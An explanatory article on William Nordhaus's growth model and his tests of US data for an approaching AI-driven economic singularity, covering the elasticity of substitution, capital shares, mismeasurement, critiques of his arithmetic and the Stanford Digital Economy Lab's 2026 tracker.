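# Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

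## The hypothesis and the growth model behind the tests

An economic singularity is a hypothetical threshold past which progress in computing and artificial intelligence makes economic growth accelerate without limit. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, built a growth model in which this happens, worked out what national statistics should look like if a country were getting close, and compared those predictions with US data. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

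He gave that answer in three versions of one paper. The first, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, is a working paper from September 2015. Nordhaus changed part of the theory and some of the tests in a January 2017 revision. The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final version, Nordhaus (2021), under the same title as the first. In its opening pages, he called his conclusion tentative and added that the tests "can give early warning signs".

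The word "singularity" came to economics from computer science. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still cleverer one. "Singularity" became a name for the moment when this process takes machines far beyond human abilities. Nordhaus objected that the computer scientists' discussion had no explicit economics. Even if people can build very clever machines, national income may not double every few years as a result. He therefore defined the singularity by economic growth and, for practical purposes, dated it from when growth passes 20 percent a year. At that rate an economy doubles in just under four years. Rich countries usually grow by 2 to 3 percent a year.

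Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of computer science, considered the same question in 1965. He believed that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity to rise at about the same pace as before. Nordhaus thinks these two beliefs are hard to reconcile. Simon had assumed that capital's share of national income, the part that goes to owners of machines, buildings and other assets rather than to workers, would stay nearly constant. Nordhaus's model is close to Simon's, except that it allows this share to change.

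### Cheap computing and everything else

The case for expecting a singularity starts from the price of computing. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. This is almost certainly a logarithmic rate, one that compounds continuously, because the data series comes from Nordhaus (2007), *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, which uses logarithmic rates throughout. A literal drop of 53 percent every year since 1940 would also far exceed the seven-trillion-fold fall that he found between hand calculation and 2006. If the rate is logarithmic, the cost fell about 41 percent a year and halved roughly every 16 months. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took new types of chip and cloud computing into account and found that the cost was still falling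 rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Rapid progress in computing does not have to speed up the economy because, as Nordhaus puts it, "the economy does not run on bits alone". People also need food, and factories need labor, energy and materials as well as information. If one input becomes almost free, the others still limit production, and how much they limit it depends on how well the cheap input can replace them.

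The *elasticity of substitution* measures how much buyers shift toward a good when its relative price falls. Suppose the price of one good falls by 1 percent relative to other goods. If buyers then raise the relative quantity they buy by 2 percent, the elasticity is two; if they raise it by half a percent, it is one half. When the elasticity is above one, the quantity rises by more than the price falls, so the good that gets cheaper takes a larger share of spending, and when it is below one, that share shrinks.

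In their survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) use food as an everyday example of low elasticity. When food was scarce, people spent a large part of their income on it, and that part shrank as food became plentiful. Factory goods, which competed with handmade ones, took up a larger part of people's income as they became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they get. The same measure applies to a firm choosing between computers and workers, where it determines whether Nordhaus's model has a singularity.

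### The demand side

Consumers could in principle raise growth by moving their spending toward whatever is improving fastest, which Nordhaus called "Baumol's cost euphoria". It is the opposite of the more familiar *Baumol effect*. The economist William Baumol argued that slowly improving sectors, such as live performance, become relatively expensive and take a rising share of spending, which slows overall growth.

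His example has two sectors, information and handicrafts. Let productivity grow 10 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. Total consumption then grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by how much people spend on each, so everything depends on where the weights go. Nordhaus showed that the ratio of the two spending shares changes at the rate

(elasticity − 1) × (difference between the two productivity growth rates).

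With an elasticity of one half, the ratio moves against information by 5 percent a year, and growth falls toward the handicraft sector's rate of zero. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio moves in favor of information by 2.5 percent a year, which is still slow. Computers took about 2 percent of spending in 2000, and their relative price was falling about 10 percent a year. At an elasticity of 1.25, their share reaches 2.6 percent after a decade, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. The shift adds 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth.

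If the process continues until information takes all spending, growth approaches 10 percent a year but goes no higher, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. In 2015 Nordhaus counted this process as a second way to reach a singularity. In 2017 he withdrew that claim and wrote that unbounded growth can arise only on the supply side. He was right to correct it, because in the two-sector example the input that makes both goods grows at a rate fixed from outside, and nothing that consumers buy adds to it. Unbounded growth requires an output that people can reinvest in production.

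### The supply side

Nordhaus's supply-side model has one product, which people can either consume or invest, and two inputs:

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *L*)

*Y* is output. *K* is *information capital*, meaning computers, communications equipment, software and similar assets. *A* is the quality of that capital, so a machine twice as good counts twice in *AK*. *L* is labor, though Nordhaus also uses it to stand for all other inputs, such as energy and ordinary buildings. Labor grows at a constant rate *n*. Quality improves at a constant rate *h*, which is the only technical progress in the model. People save a constant fraction *s* of output and turn it into new capital, so the capital stock rises by *sY* each year, a growth rate of *sY*/*K*.

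Put together, these assumptions give the growth rate of output:

growth of *Y* = *α* × (*h* + *sY*/*K*) + (1 − *α*) × *n*

Here *α* is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital *AK* rises by 1 percent. Under perfect competition it equals capital's share of income, so data on that share can provide evidence about an approaching singularity. In the equation, higher output also increases saving, which adds capital and raises output again. Whether this feedback fades or becomes self-reinforcing depends on how *α* changes as effective capital grows relative to labor, which is determined by the elasticity of substitution between the two.

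If the elasticity is below one, capital becomes abundant and cheap, its share of income falls toward zero, and output growth falls to *n*, the growth rate of the labor force, so growth per head falls to zero. Nordhaus writes that rapid improvements in information technology "will eventually be irrelevant to the economy".

That result depends on putting all technical progress into machines, so it is not a forecast of stagnation. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the later version of their survey, say that today's economy has an elasticity no higher than one. Income per head has still grown because technology has also made labor more productive, by about 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Nordhaus left out that kind of progress to isolate the effect of better information capital.

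With an elasticity of exactly one (economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case), capital's share stays where it is and growth settles at

*n* + [*α* / (1 − *α*)] × *h*.

If capital's share of income is one third and machines improve by 10 percent a year, output per head would grow at a fast but constant 5 percent a year.

Above one, things change completely. Capital gets cheaper, firms use so much more of it that its share of income rises, and the share tends to one. Labor stops being a bottleneck. Nordhaus has an illustration from aviation: cutting a crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none removes the limit. In the end output is simply proportional to effective capital, *Y* = *cAK*, with *c* a constant. The ratio *Y*/*K* then equals *cA*, which rises at the rate *h*, and the growth equation becomes

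growth of *Y* = *h* + *sY*/*K*, where *Y*/*K* itself grows at the rate *h*.

So the growth rate contains a term that rises exponentially. If machines improve by 10 percent a year and, at some date in this late phase, the capital stock is also growing by 10 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent. The growth rate of capital doubles about every seven years, so output growth reaches 30 percent after seven years, 50 percent after 14 and 90 percent after 21. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson noted that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

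Growth accelerates only if machines keep improving and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one. If machines stopped improving, capital could still reproduce itself, but output would grow at a constant rate. If the elasticity were one or less, labor would limit growth even if machines kept improving.

"Unbounded" here means that the growth rate eventually exceeds any given number. Output is still finite at every date, whereas in some other models it becomes infinite within a finite time. No economy could follow Nordhaus's path forever, and Trammell and Korinek treat such paths as benchmarks that an economy might resemble until land, energy or something else runs short. Nordhaus was fairly relaxed about such limits. He estimated that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But computing is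 the most favorable example, and the energy needed to make steel or move freight has not fallen by anything similar.

### Why the acceleration takes seventy years

Nordhaus simulated the model numerically to check that the result was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. He held labor constant, let information capital improve by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. For decades, capital's share rises slowly, and growth rises with it. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent, and after about 70 years it goes, as he puts it, "off the charts".

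Wages also soar, which surprised Nordhaus. In year 80 they grow by 200 percent a year, even though labor's share of income is approaching zero. Labor and capital are still imperfect substitutes at an elasticity of 1.25, so each worker becomes more valuable as machines multiply. With labor fixed, wages in this model grow four fifths as fast as output, because their growth rate is output's growth rate divided by the elasticity. Trammell and Korinek point out that wages stagnate only if machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

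But the average wage can hide large differences between workers. When Nordhaus divided labor into skilled and unskilled workers and made machines perfect substitutes only for the unskilled, the unskilled wage fell along with the price of capital while skilled wages rose rapidly. He compared the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium for it until adding machines arrived.

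Why does an economy with machines that improve by 10 percent every year need most of a lifetime to get going? The answer is in the equation for income shares, which Nordhaus gives in an appendix. When the elasticity is constant, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share grows at the rate

[(elasticity − 1) / elasticity] × growth of *AK*/*L*.

At an elasticity of 1.25 the fraction in brackets is one fifth, so the falling price of what capital produces offsets four fifths of the growth in effective capital. The formula for consumers gave one quarter at the same elasticity because it starts from prices, while this one starts from quantities.

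Some rough arithmetic, not Nordhaus's own, shows how this affects the timing. Assume that capital starts with 35 percent of income, so the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 35 to 65, or 0.54. When capital's share reaches 80 percent, the ratio is 4. If the capital stock grows by 3 percent a year and its quality by 10, effective capital per worker grows by 13 percent a year but the ratio of shares grows by only 2.6 percent. Getting from 0.54 to 4 then takes about 77 years. In the model, the capital stock's growth speeds up because faster output growth means more investment. Including this acceleration shortens the time to about 60 years, at which point output is growing by a little over 20 percent a year, in line with Nordhaus's simulation.

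The wait is very sensitive to the elasticity. The table repeats the simple calculation, with effective capital per worker growing at a constant 13 percent a year.

| Elasticity of substitution | Part of capital's growth that reaches the share ratio | Years for capital's share to go from 35 to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | one eleventh | 170 |
| 1.25 | one fifth | 77 |
| 1.5 | one third | 46 |
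| 2 | one half | 31 |

The share stays constant if the elasticity is one and falls if the elasticity is lower. A difference of a few tenths in the elasticity therefore determines whether a singularity arrives within a working life, in the twenty-second century, or never. Nordhaus could not reliably determine from US data whether the elasticity differs from one.

The result also depends on the starting share. All capital in the United States, including houses and factory buildings, earns roughly 35 percent of income, but *K* in the model is only information capital, which earns much less. If its share started at 5 percent, it would take about 167 years to reach 80 percent with an elasticity of 1.25 and the same 13 percent growth.

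## The tests and what they found in US data

In 2015, Nordhaus used six supply-side tests and one test of consumer demand. Five of the seven were negative and two were positive. In the 2017 revision, he replaced the tests of capital prices and wages with tests of the elasticity of substitution and the mismeasurement of productivity. He kept the demand test but stopped counting it because he had concluded that demand cannot produce a singularity. Of the six tests he counted, four were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive. The 2021 article has the same six, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

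| Sign of an approaching singularity | 2015 verdict | 2017 verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | not a test | ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | negative | negative |
| Rising capital share of income | positive, about 100 years away | positive, about 100 years away |
| Accelerating rise in the capital-output ratio | negative | negative |
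| Rising share of information capital in the capital stock | positive, over 100 years away | positive, over 100 years away |
| Productivity gains hidden by mismeasurement | discussed, not a test | negative |
| Ever faster fall in capital prices | negative | dropped |
| Faster wage growth | negative | dropped |
| Spending shifts toward fast-improving goods | negative | negative, not counted |

### The elasticity of substitution

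Robin Hanson pointed out on Overcoming Bias that the 2015 tests left out the model's central condition, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one, and he put the best estimates below one. Published estimates fall on both sides of one. Nordhaus lists a 1976 study by Ernst Berndt with values around 1.2 and a 2008 survey in which Robert Chirinko favors a value below one. He also lists two papers from 2014, one by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman with an estimate of about 1.25, and one by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval with an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing.

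Nordhaus then made his own estimate from official data on US business for 1948 to 2014. A rise in capital's share of income as capital per worker grows suggests an elasticity above one, and a fall suggests an elasticity below one. But technology can also change the shares. If it improves capital and labor equally, it doesn't affect them, and the estimated elasticity is 1.08. If it steadily favors one of them, the equation needs a time trend to account for the effect, and the estimate is 0.66. Both estimates differ significantly from one, but neither does once he corrects for errors that persist from year to year, so he called the test ambiguous.

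There is some reason to prefer the lower elasticity estimate, which includes a time trend. The singularity model puts all technical progress into capital, and such one-sided progress calls for a trend unless the official capital data already include all the improvement in machines. Even the higher estimate, 1.08, would not bring the singularity close. If effective capital per worker grew by 13 percent a year, capital's share of income would take about 208 years to rise from 35 to 80 percent, the singularity threshold in Nordhaus's simulation.

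He also used a cruder method to estimate elasticities for information capital, comparing the change in each type of capital's relative price with the change in its share of the total capital stock. Information-processing equipment had an elasticity of 1.57 over 1929–2015 but only 0.71 over 2000–15. Software's elasticity was still above one in the later period, at 1.25. However, these estimates measure how readily firms replace other kinds of capital with computers, while the model depends on how readily computers replace workers. The method also attributes every change in a share to price, and it can give implausible results, such as an elasticity of 387 for research and development in 1989–2000, presumably because the relative price hardly changed.

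### Productivity growth

The most obvious sign of a singularity would be productivity growth that keeps rising. Nordhaus looked at *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that growth in measured labor and capital does not explain. In decade-by-decade data since 1890, its growth rate rose to a peak in the 1950s and has been low since 1970. It averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14. His earlier analysis, in 2015, used only postwar data and found average growth of 1.3 percent a year for 1949–2014, with slightly slower growth after 1990 than before.

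Nordhaus noted that faster productivity growth could have many causes, so a positive result would not have meant much. The negative result is more informative, though total factor productivity is an odd measure to use for this model. If statisticians counted every improvement in machines as extra capital, total factor productivity would not grow at all in the model, even during the singularity, because labor and effective capital explain all of output. If they counted none of the improvement, total factor productivity would grow at capital's share times the rate at which machines improve, so if machines improved by 10 percent a year, it could grow by at most 10 percent a year. Output per worker, by contrast, would take off. Nordhaus mentions it as an alternative sign, but the growth rates he reports for this test are for total factor productivity.

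### Capital's share of income

Nordhaus measured capital's share as all income other than labor compensation, from 1948 on, for the whole economy and for business outside farming. Both series have risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by nearly 0.5 since 2000. He extended the steepest trend, 0.47 points a year for the whole economy, in a straight line. It reaches 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on which years he used to fit the trend. (His summary table rounds this to 100 years.)

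Nordhaus called the projection "primitive". It uses a straight line, while the share in the model follows an S-shaped curve, but the difference is small here. His date implies that the share was about 40 percent in 2015. Starting there with the same initial slope, the straight line reaches 80 percent after 85 years and an S-curve does so after about 91.

A bigger problem is that capital's share of income could have risen for reasons unrelated to a singularity. The test is positive because the share moved in the right direction, but Nordhaus's measure of capital income includes depreciation, mineral royalties, the income of the self-employed and some wages. Economists such as Matthew Rognlie have attributed much of the increase to housing, which is not information capital. Nordhaus treated his estimate as an upper bound and said that nobody understood the rise well enough to connect it with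 better computers.

### The amount and kind of capital

The *capital-output ratio* is the capital stock divided by yearly output. Nordhaus expected it to rise at an accelerating rate near a singularity if capital is measured in efficiency units (adjusted for quality), as it is in the data he used. For all private capital, the ratio fell by 0.5 percent a year in 1960–90, 1.2 percent a year in the 1990s and 0.2 percent a year in 2000–12, so he scored the test as negative.

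Nordhaus's conclusion depends on looking at all capital. Information-processing equipment grew faster than output, by 6.4 percent a year in the first period, 5.5 in the second and 3.9 in the third. He described these increases as modest and too small to raise the total.

Nordhaus tested for an accelerating ratio of capital to output, but his model does not imply one, so the slowdown in those rates is also weaker evidence against a singularity than it looks. With a constant labor force, effective capital outgrows output by its own growth rate times labor's share of income. If capital starts with 35 percent of income and effective capital grows by 13 percent a year, the ratio rises by about 8.5 percent a year. Once capital earns 80 percent and output is growing by 20 percent, the ratio rises by only 5 percent a year, and later it levels off. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this test out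 of its own list because the ratio could move in either direction. A falling ratio for total capital still fits badly with the early phase of the model, when the ratio should be rising.

The composition of the capital stock gave his other positive result. As an economy nears the singularity, information capital should approach 100 percent of all capital. Nordhaus used the current cost of private assets:

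| Share of private capital stock | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| of which research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Computers' share of the capital stock fell after 1990. The quantity of computing grew much faster than output, but computer prices fell faster still. The shares of software and research rose. Nordhaus extended the 1960–2012 growth rate and found that information capital would not reach 80 percent of the capital stock within a century.

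Equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 percent of the capital stock in 1960 to 9.1 percent in 1990 and 10.1 percent in 2012. Their share would reach 80 percent in just under 140 years at the average growth rate for the whole period, or in more than 400 years at the rate since 1990. Neither number is a forecast of the singularity, because the 80 percent threshold in Nordhaus's simulation is for capital's share of income, and here he applied it to information capital's share of the capital stock.

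### Capital prices, wages and consumer spending

Both tests that Nordhaus dropped had been negative. Nordhaus expected the price of capital goods to fall ever faster as computers spread through the economy. Relative to wages, the price of all private capital fell by 1.4 percent a year in 1960–90, 1.5 percent in the 1990s and only 0.5 percent in 2000–12. Wages should have accelerated too, but real hourly compensation in the whole economy grew by 1.8 percent a year in 1960–90, 2.0 percent in the 1990s and only 1.1 percent in 2000–13.

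For the demand test, Nordhaus used data going back to 1929 on up to 90 categories of consumer spending to check whether categories with falling relative prices gained or lost share. Over the whole period they tended to lose share, so demand was inelastic. The estimate for 1990–2013 has the opposite sign but is not statistically significant. The shift in spending lowered consumption growth by at most about 0.1 percentage points a year, and most of that came from gasoline, which people keep buying when its price jumps.

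### Do the statistics miss the gains?

These results could be misleading if official statistics fail to record what digital technology produces. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2015 that people underrate Silicon Valley "because we don't have a good way to measure it." Statisticians calculate real output by adjusting spending for price changes. If a phone gets much better and costs the same, its price has in effect fallen. A price index that misses the improvement makes real growth look too low.

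Nordhaus agreed that price indexes miss some improvements in products. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics told him that, as of 2016, they made no explicit adjustment for the quality of cell phones. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 and was roughly as good as a separate camera costing $100 to $200. The economist Jerry Hausman had estimated that the late inclusion of cell phones in price indexes distorted the measured price of telecommunications by about 2 percentage points a year. But phones, telecommunications and internet access made up only 2.3 percent of consumer spending, so an error of that size would understate consumption growth by just 0.05 percentage points a year.

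Errors in price indexes barely affect the two positive tests, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock, because both are ratios of money values, as Nordhaus explained in 2015. The errors affect the productivity and wage tests much more. The projected dates for the two positive tests are a century or so away.

His main reply to Varian concerned technology that businesses buy. In 2002 businesses accounted for 77 percent of the $1,217 billion spent on information technology in the US. If an airline gets software that is far better than the statistics show, it might fly more passengers with the same planes and crews. The extra passengers count in its output, but the improvement in the software doesn't count in its inputs, so its measured productivity rises. If gains like this were large and widespread, productivity growth should have jumped in industries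 that use computers but don't make them.

Nordhaus looked for that jump in official data for 1987–2014 and scored the test as negative. Computer and electronics manufacturing had the fastest productivity growth, at 7.6 percent a year, but its growth slowed from 11.0 percent before 2000 to 4.5 percent afterwards. Air transportation came next at 2.7 percent. Productivity growth sped up after 2000 in 14 of the 34 industries and sectors in his table and slowed in the other 20. It sped up the most in data processing, but oil and gas extraction was second, and nothing suggests that heavy users of computers did better as a group.

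This is good evidence against a large hidden acceleration in industries whose output is easy to count. Nordhaus named steel and corn as suitable cases and finance and health care as poor ones. If better software leads to a more accurate diagnosis, but statisticians count only the visit to the doctor, the gain is missing from the measured output of both software and health care. His argument also works better for services that firms use up in production than for computers bought as investment. Investment is part of GDP, so underrating a new computer lowers measured output directly, before its benefits appear elsewhere.

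Consumers buy the rest of the technology, and Nordhaus miscalculated how much these purchases could bias measured productivity growth. He put them at about 2.5 percent of GDP and supposed that statisticians understate productivity growth in these products by 10 percent a year, which he considered "surely an upper bound". He says in both the 2015 and the 2017 versions that this would bias total productivity growth by 0.025 percent a year, too little to matter for the productivity slowdown. The correct figure is 10 percent of 2.5 percent, or 0.25 percent a year, which is ten times as much.

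An error of a quarter of a percentage point is large when measured productivity is growing by 1.0 percent a year. It would explain most of the gap between that rate and the 1.3 percent average for 1949–2014, if the older statistics had no similar bias. Nordhaus's numbers therefore do not support his claim that errors in consumer technology hardly affect the slowdown. They do support his answer about the singularity, because productivity growth of 1.25 percent is still far from explosive, and a constant error raises growth without making it accelerate. Even if the statistics missed 40 percent a year of improvement in these products, they would understate growth by only one percentage point.

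The 2015 version's estimate of the value of free internet services also looks too low. Nordhaus based it on the time people spend using them. He assumed that 245 million adults were online for 1.5 hours a day, with one third of that time for personal use. He valued an hour online at $18 and the activity it replaced at half as much. He concluded that the services were worth $135 billion a year, which would add 0.04 percent a year to productivity growth since 1995. His assumptions give about $400 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent a year. Applying the one third twice would produce his figure. He left this calculation out of the 2017 revision.

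For mismeasurement to explain a slowdown, the errors must have grown, and economists disagree about whether they did. Nordhaus cited Robert Gordon's argument that statistics missed far more value in earlier inventions, such as indoor plumbing, electricity and antibiotics, than they miss in information technology. Nakamura (2020), in *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S.*, argued that the errors have grown in this century, because share prices, profits and investment in intangible assets were very high and measured output had not grown fast enough to justify them. Chad Syverson took the opposite view in *Challenges to mismeasurement explanations for the U.S. productivity slowdown*. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology a country produced or consumed. That is hard to explain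 if unmeasured digital output caused the slowdown. High profits and share prices are weaker evidence, because they could also come from market power or investors' hopes.

### A tentative verdict

The conclusion was tentative because, as Nordhaus wrote in 2015, it rested on "economic trends to date". The capital-stock data end in 2012 and the productivity data in 2014. The 2021 article probably did not extend them much. In Nordhaus's *Data and Code* (2021), the capital-stock spreadsheet was last modified in June 2014, and the one on industry productivity has an October 2016 date in its name. From the first version on, he hoped the tests would let economists keep a "running scoreboard", and he invited anyone concerned about a coming singularity to repeat them as new data arrived.

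## Whether the tests would give warning in time

Nordhaus reasoned that signs of a singularity would appear in national statistics well before growth took off. Since most of those signs are missing, he concluded that a singularity is not near. Their absence supports this conclusion only if an approaching singularity would have produced them by now.

### How early the signs would appear

In a discussion of Nordhaus's paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that if AI starts to improve itself very fast once it crosses some threshold, the effect "is almost by definition invisible in present data". On this view, economy-wide data would show nothing unusual until after AI had crossed the threshold.

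In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus wrote that a world in which owners of capital receive nearly all income is far off and "will flash warning signals", so people will have time to think about how to organize it. That holds in his simulation, where capital's share starts to rise at once and growth becomes extremely fast only after about 70 years. But he assumed that machines improve by 10 percent a year forever. The simulation has no threshold for AI to cross, so we cannot use it to estimate how much notice a sudden jump would give.

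The commenter is right that national income statistics would not reveal a breakthrough inside a laboratory, but Nordhaus was describing a different event. He defined the singularity by economic growth, which cannot reach 20 percent until firms have bought the new machines, powered them and put them to work across the economy. That process takes time and leaves traces in economic data.

Some signs of an approaching singularity would be very faint at first. Suppose information capital earns 5 percent of income, its effective quantity per worker grows by 13 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Information capital then adds 0.65 percentage points to annual growth. Ten years later it adds 0.83 points, an increase too small for anyone to pick out in productivity data. The contribution takes about 39 years to rise by a full point. An economy in the early decades of Nordhaus's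 own process would therefore show roughly flat productivity growth. His conclusion still holds, because the takeoff on this path is more than a century away. Although the negative productivity test is good evidence against a singularity that is close, it is weak evidence about whether one is coming at all.

On Overcoming Bias in 2015, Robin Hanson treated the results of Nordhaus's tests as evidence about one model among many. He thought the paper set a good standard for rival models, and he asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fits the data better. That seems fair. The data count against Nordhaus's version, and people who believe in another version should say what it predicts.

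In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a 2021 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said that economic arguments alone would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent, with a meaningful chance of one soon. Another guessed that Nordhaus would go no higher than 10 percent.

A third participant asked whether the paper should displace David Roodman's model, which was fitted to the long-run acceleration of economic output. Max Daniel thought not, because Roodman's model allows for random shocks and assumes less about what causes growth, while Nordhaus's contains more theory about the inputs to production. The first participant agreed and added that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data, but also thought that periods of acceleration and of stagnation tend to persist, so about 40 years of relative stagnation should push back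 a forecast like Roodman's by at least 20 to 40 years. This inference is modest and does not depend on Nordhaus's model being right.

### What the capital tests measure

Nordhaus's income-share test measures the share of income going to all capital, although his model concerns only information capital. That share could stay flat while income shifted from other kinds of capital to information capital, and the test would miss the shift.

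A better test would follow the income of the relevant capital alone. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose this for AI, which they treat as a bundle of software, data and computing power. They would track AI capital's share of income and the cost of using it. If the cost falls relative to wages, a rising share means that the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is above one, and a shrinking share means that it is below one.

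Even this measure would lag, because firms have to redesign their work before AI pays off, so the share at first understates how far AI will eventually replace labor. Cloud computing also distorts the figures for individual industries. If a hospital rents an AI system by subscription instead of buying it, the hospital records an ordinary purchase rather than a capital asset, and the income appears as profit in the software industry. The economy-wide total is unaffected, but the industry figures would understate how far AI has spread beyond the software industry. A few leading AI developers also account for most of the investment, so for now the totals mainly reflect what those firms do.

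The capital-output ratio has a different problem, because its direction depends on how one counts capital. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise ever faster, while the Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects it to fall in the end, and both can be right about the same economy. In the early phase of the model, capital earns 35 percent of income and output grows by about 4.5 percent a year. Capital in efficiency units grows by 13 percent a year, so the ratio rises by about 8.5 percent a year. But only 3 of those 13 points come from additional machines, so if one counts the machines without their efficiency gains, the ratio falls by about 1.5 percent a year.

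In the late phase, the ratio in efficiency units levels off, while output per machine keeps doubling every seven years. Official statistics adjust for some improvements in quality and miss others, so they fall between the two measures. A falling ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement the statistics miss.

### If information capital grows faster

Nordhaus dated the singularity by extending past trends. The equation for income shares gives another way to estimate the date and shows how much it depends on the growth rate of effective capital per worker. The table starts from the assumption that information capital earns 5 percent of income, and gives the years until it earns 80 percent, Nordhaus's threshold. The growth rates compound continuously, so at 90 percent, effective capital per worker multiplies by about 2.5 every year.

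| Growth of effective information capital per worker | Years at an elasticity of 1.25 | Years at an elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% a year | 167 | 67 |
| 30% a year | 72 | 29 |
| 90% a year | 24 | 10 |

The estimate of "a century or more" depends on slow growth in information capital and an elasticity not far above one. With faster growth and a higher elasticity, it falls to a decade.

The lack of acceleration is strong evidence that the whole economy is not on the fastest path now. Capital that earned 5 percent of income and grew by 90 percent a year would by itself add 4.5 percentage points to output growth, about twice the total growth of the US economy in late 2025. But a smaller category, such as AI chips and the models that run on them, could still be growing that fast. If it earned half a percent of income, it would add less than half a point to output growth, which ordinary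 fluctuations could easily hide.

When capital grows this fast, a capital share of 80 percent is also too late a threshold. With a fixed labor force, output growth equals capital's share times the growth of effective capital, so at 90 percent capital growth, output growth reaches 20 percent when the share is only 22 percent.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the warning time. The warning starts in the year when information capital adds one percentage point to growth, which is enough for economists to notice if it lasts, and ends in the year when it adds 20. If effective capital grows by 30 percent a year, this interval is about 68 years at an elasticity of 1.25 and 27 years at an elasticity of 2. If it grows by 90 percent a year, the intervals are about 18 and 7 years. Faster growth would also bring more investment, which would shorten all four intervals. There is some warning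 in every case, but seven years is a short time when agencies revise the statistics for years and economists need several more years to interpret them.

### The return on capital

In both the 2015 and 2017 versions of his paper, Nordhaus wrote that the rate of return on capital and real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) fall to zero as growth accelerates, but his own equations imply the reverse. He did not include interest rates among his tests.

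In the model, one more machine adds capital's share times output per machine, *α* × *Y*/*K*, to yearly output. Near the singularity, *α* approaches one and *Y*/*K* rises as fast as machines improve. If quality improves by 10 percent a year, the yearly return on a machine can rise from 10 percent of its cost to about 27 percent over ten years of this phase. Wear and tear lowers the return by a constant amount, so the return still rises without limit.

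The return on capital falls to zero in the opposite case, when the elasticity is below one and capital becomes so plentiful that more of it is nearly useless. Nordhaus discusses that case in the same passage, as the future John Maynard Keynes imagined, and may have carried its conclusion over by mistake. The error affects none of his six tests. But anyone who used his statement to interpret the bond market would count rising real interest rates as evidence against a singularity, although in the model they are evidence for one.

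### Stanford's tracker

On June 10, 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of regularly updated measures of AI's economic effects. One part, the Transformation Tracker (first called the Takeoff Tracker), is a direct successor to Nordhaus's tests.

The tracker uses three of his signs: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It leaves out the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and the capital-output ratio because its direction is uncertain. It also omits unmeasured productivity for now because no regular estimates exist, but the lab plans to add it from its own project on the value that GDP leaves out.

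New indicators cover growth in output and in output per hour, the ten-year real interest rate, energy use and electricity generation. The most original is the *network-adjusted private capital share*, the fraction of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with owners of private capital, counted across the whole supply chain from the seller to the makers of parts and the suppliers of raw materials. If it reached 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making machines with no paid human work anywhere in the chain. This indicator comes closer than anything in Nordhaus's own list to measuring what drives his model, which is capital that reproduces itself.

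To grade an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually from 1997. They then simulate the values it might have taken after 2019 if the trend had gone flat in 2010 and only ordinary fluctuations remained. An actual value in the top 5 percent of the simulated range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one in the next 15 percent counts as mild evidence. A value in the bottom 20 percent counts as contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

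| Grade on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private nonresidential assets |
| Mild | Real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, output per hour and energy use; network-adjusted capital share in electronics and in the highest-scoring industry |
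| Contradictory | None |

The lab's overall verdict was that it saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

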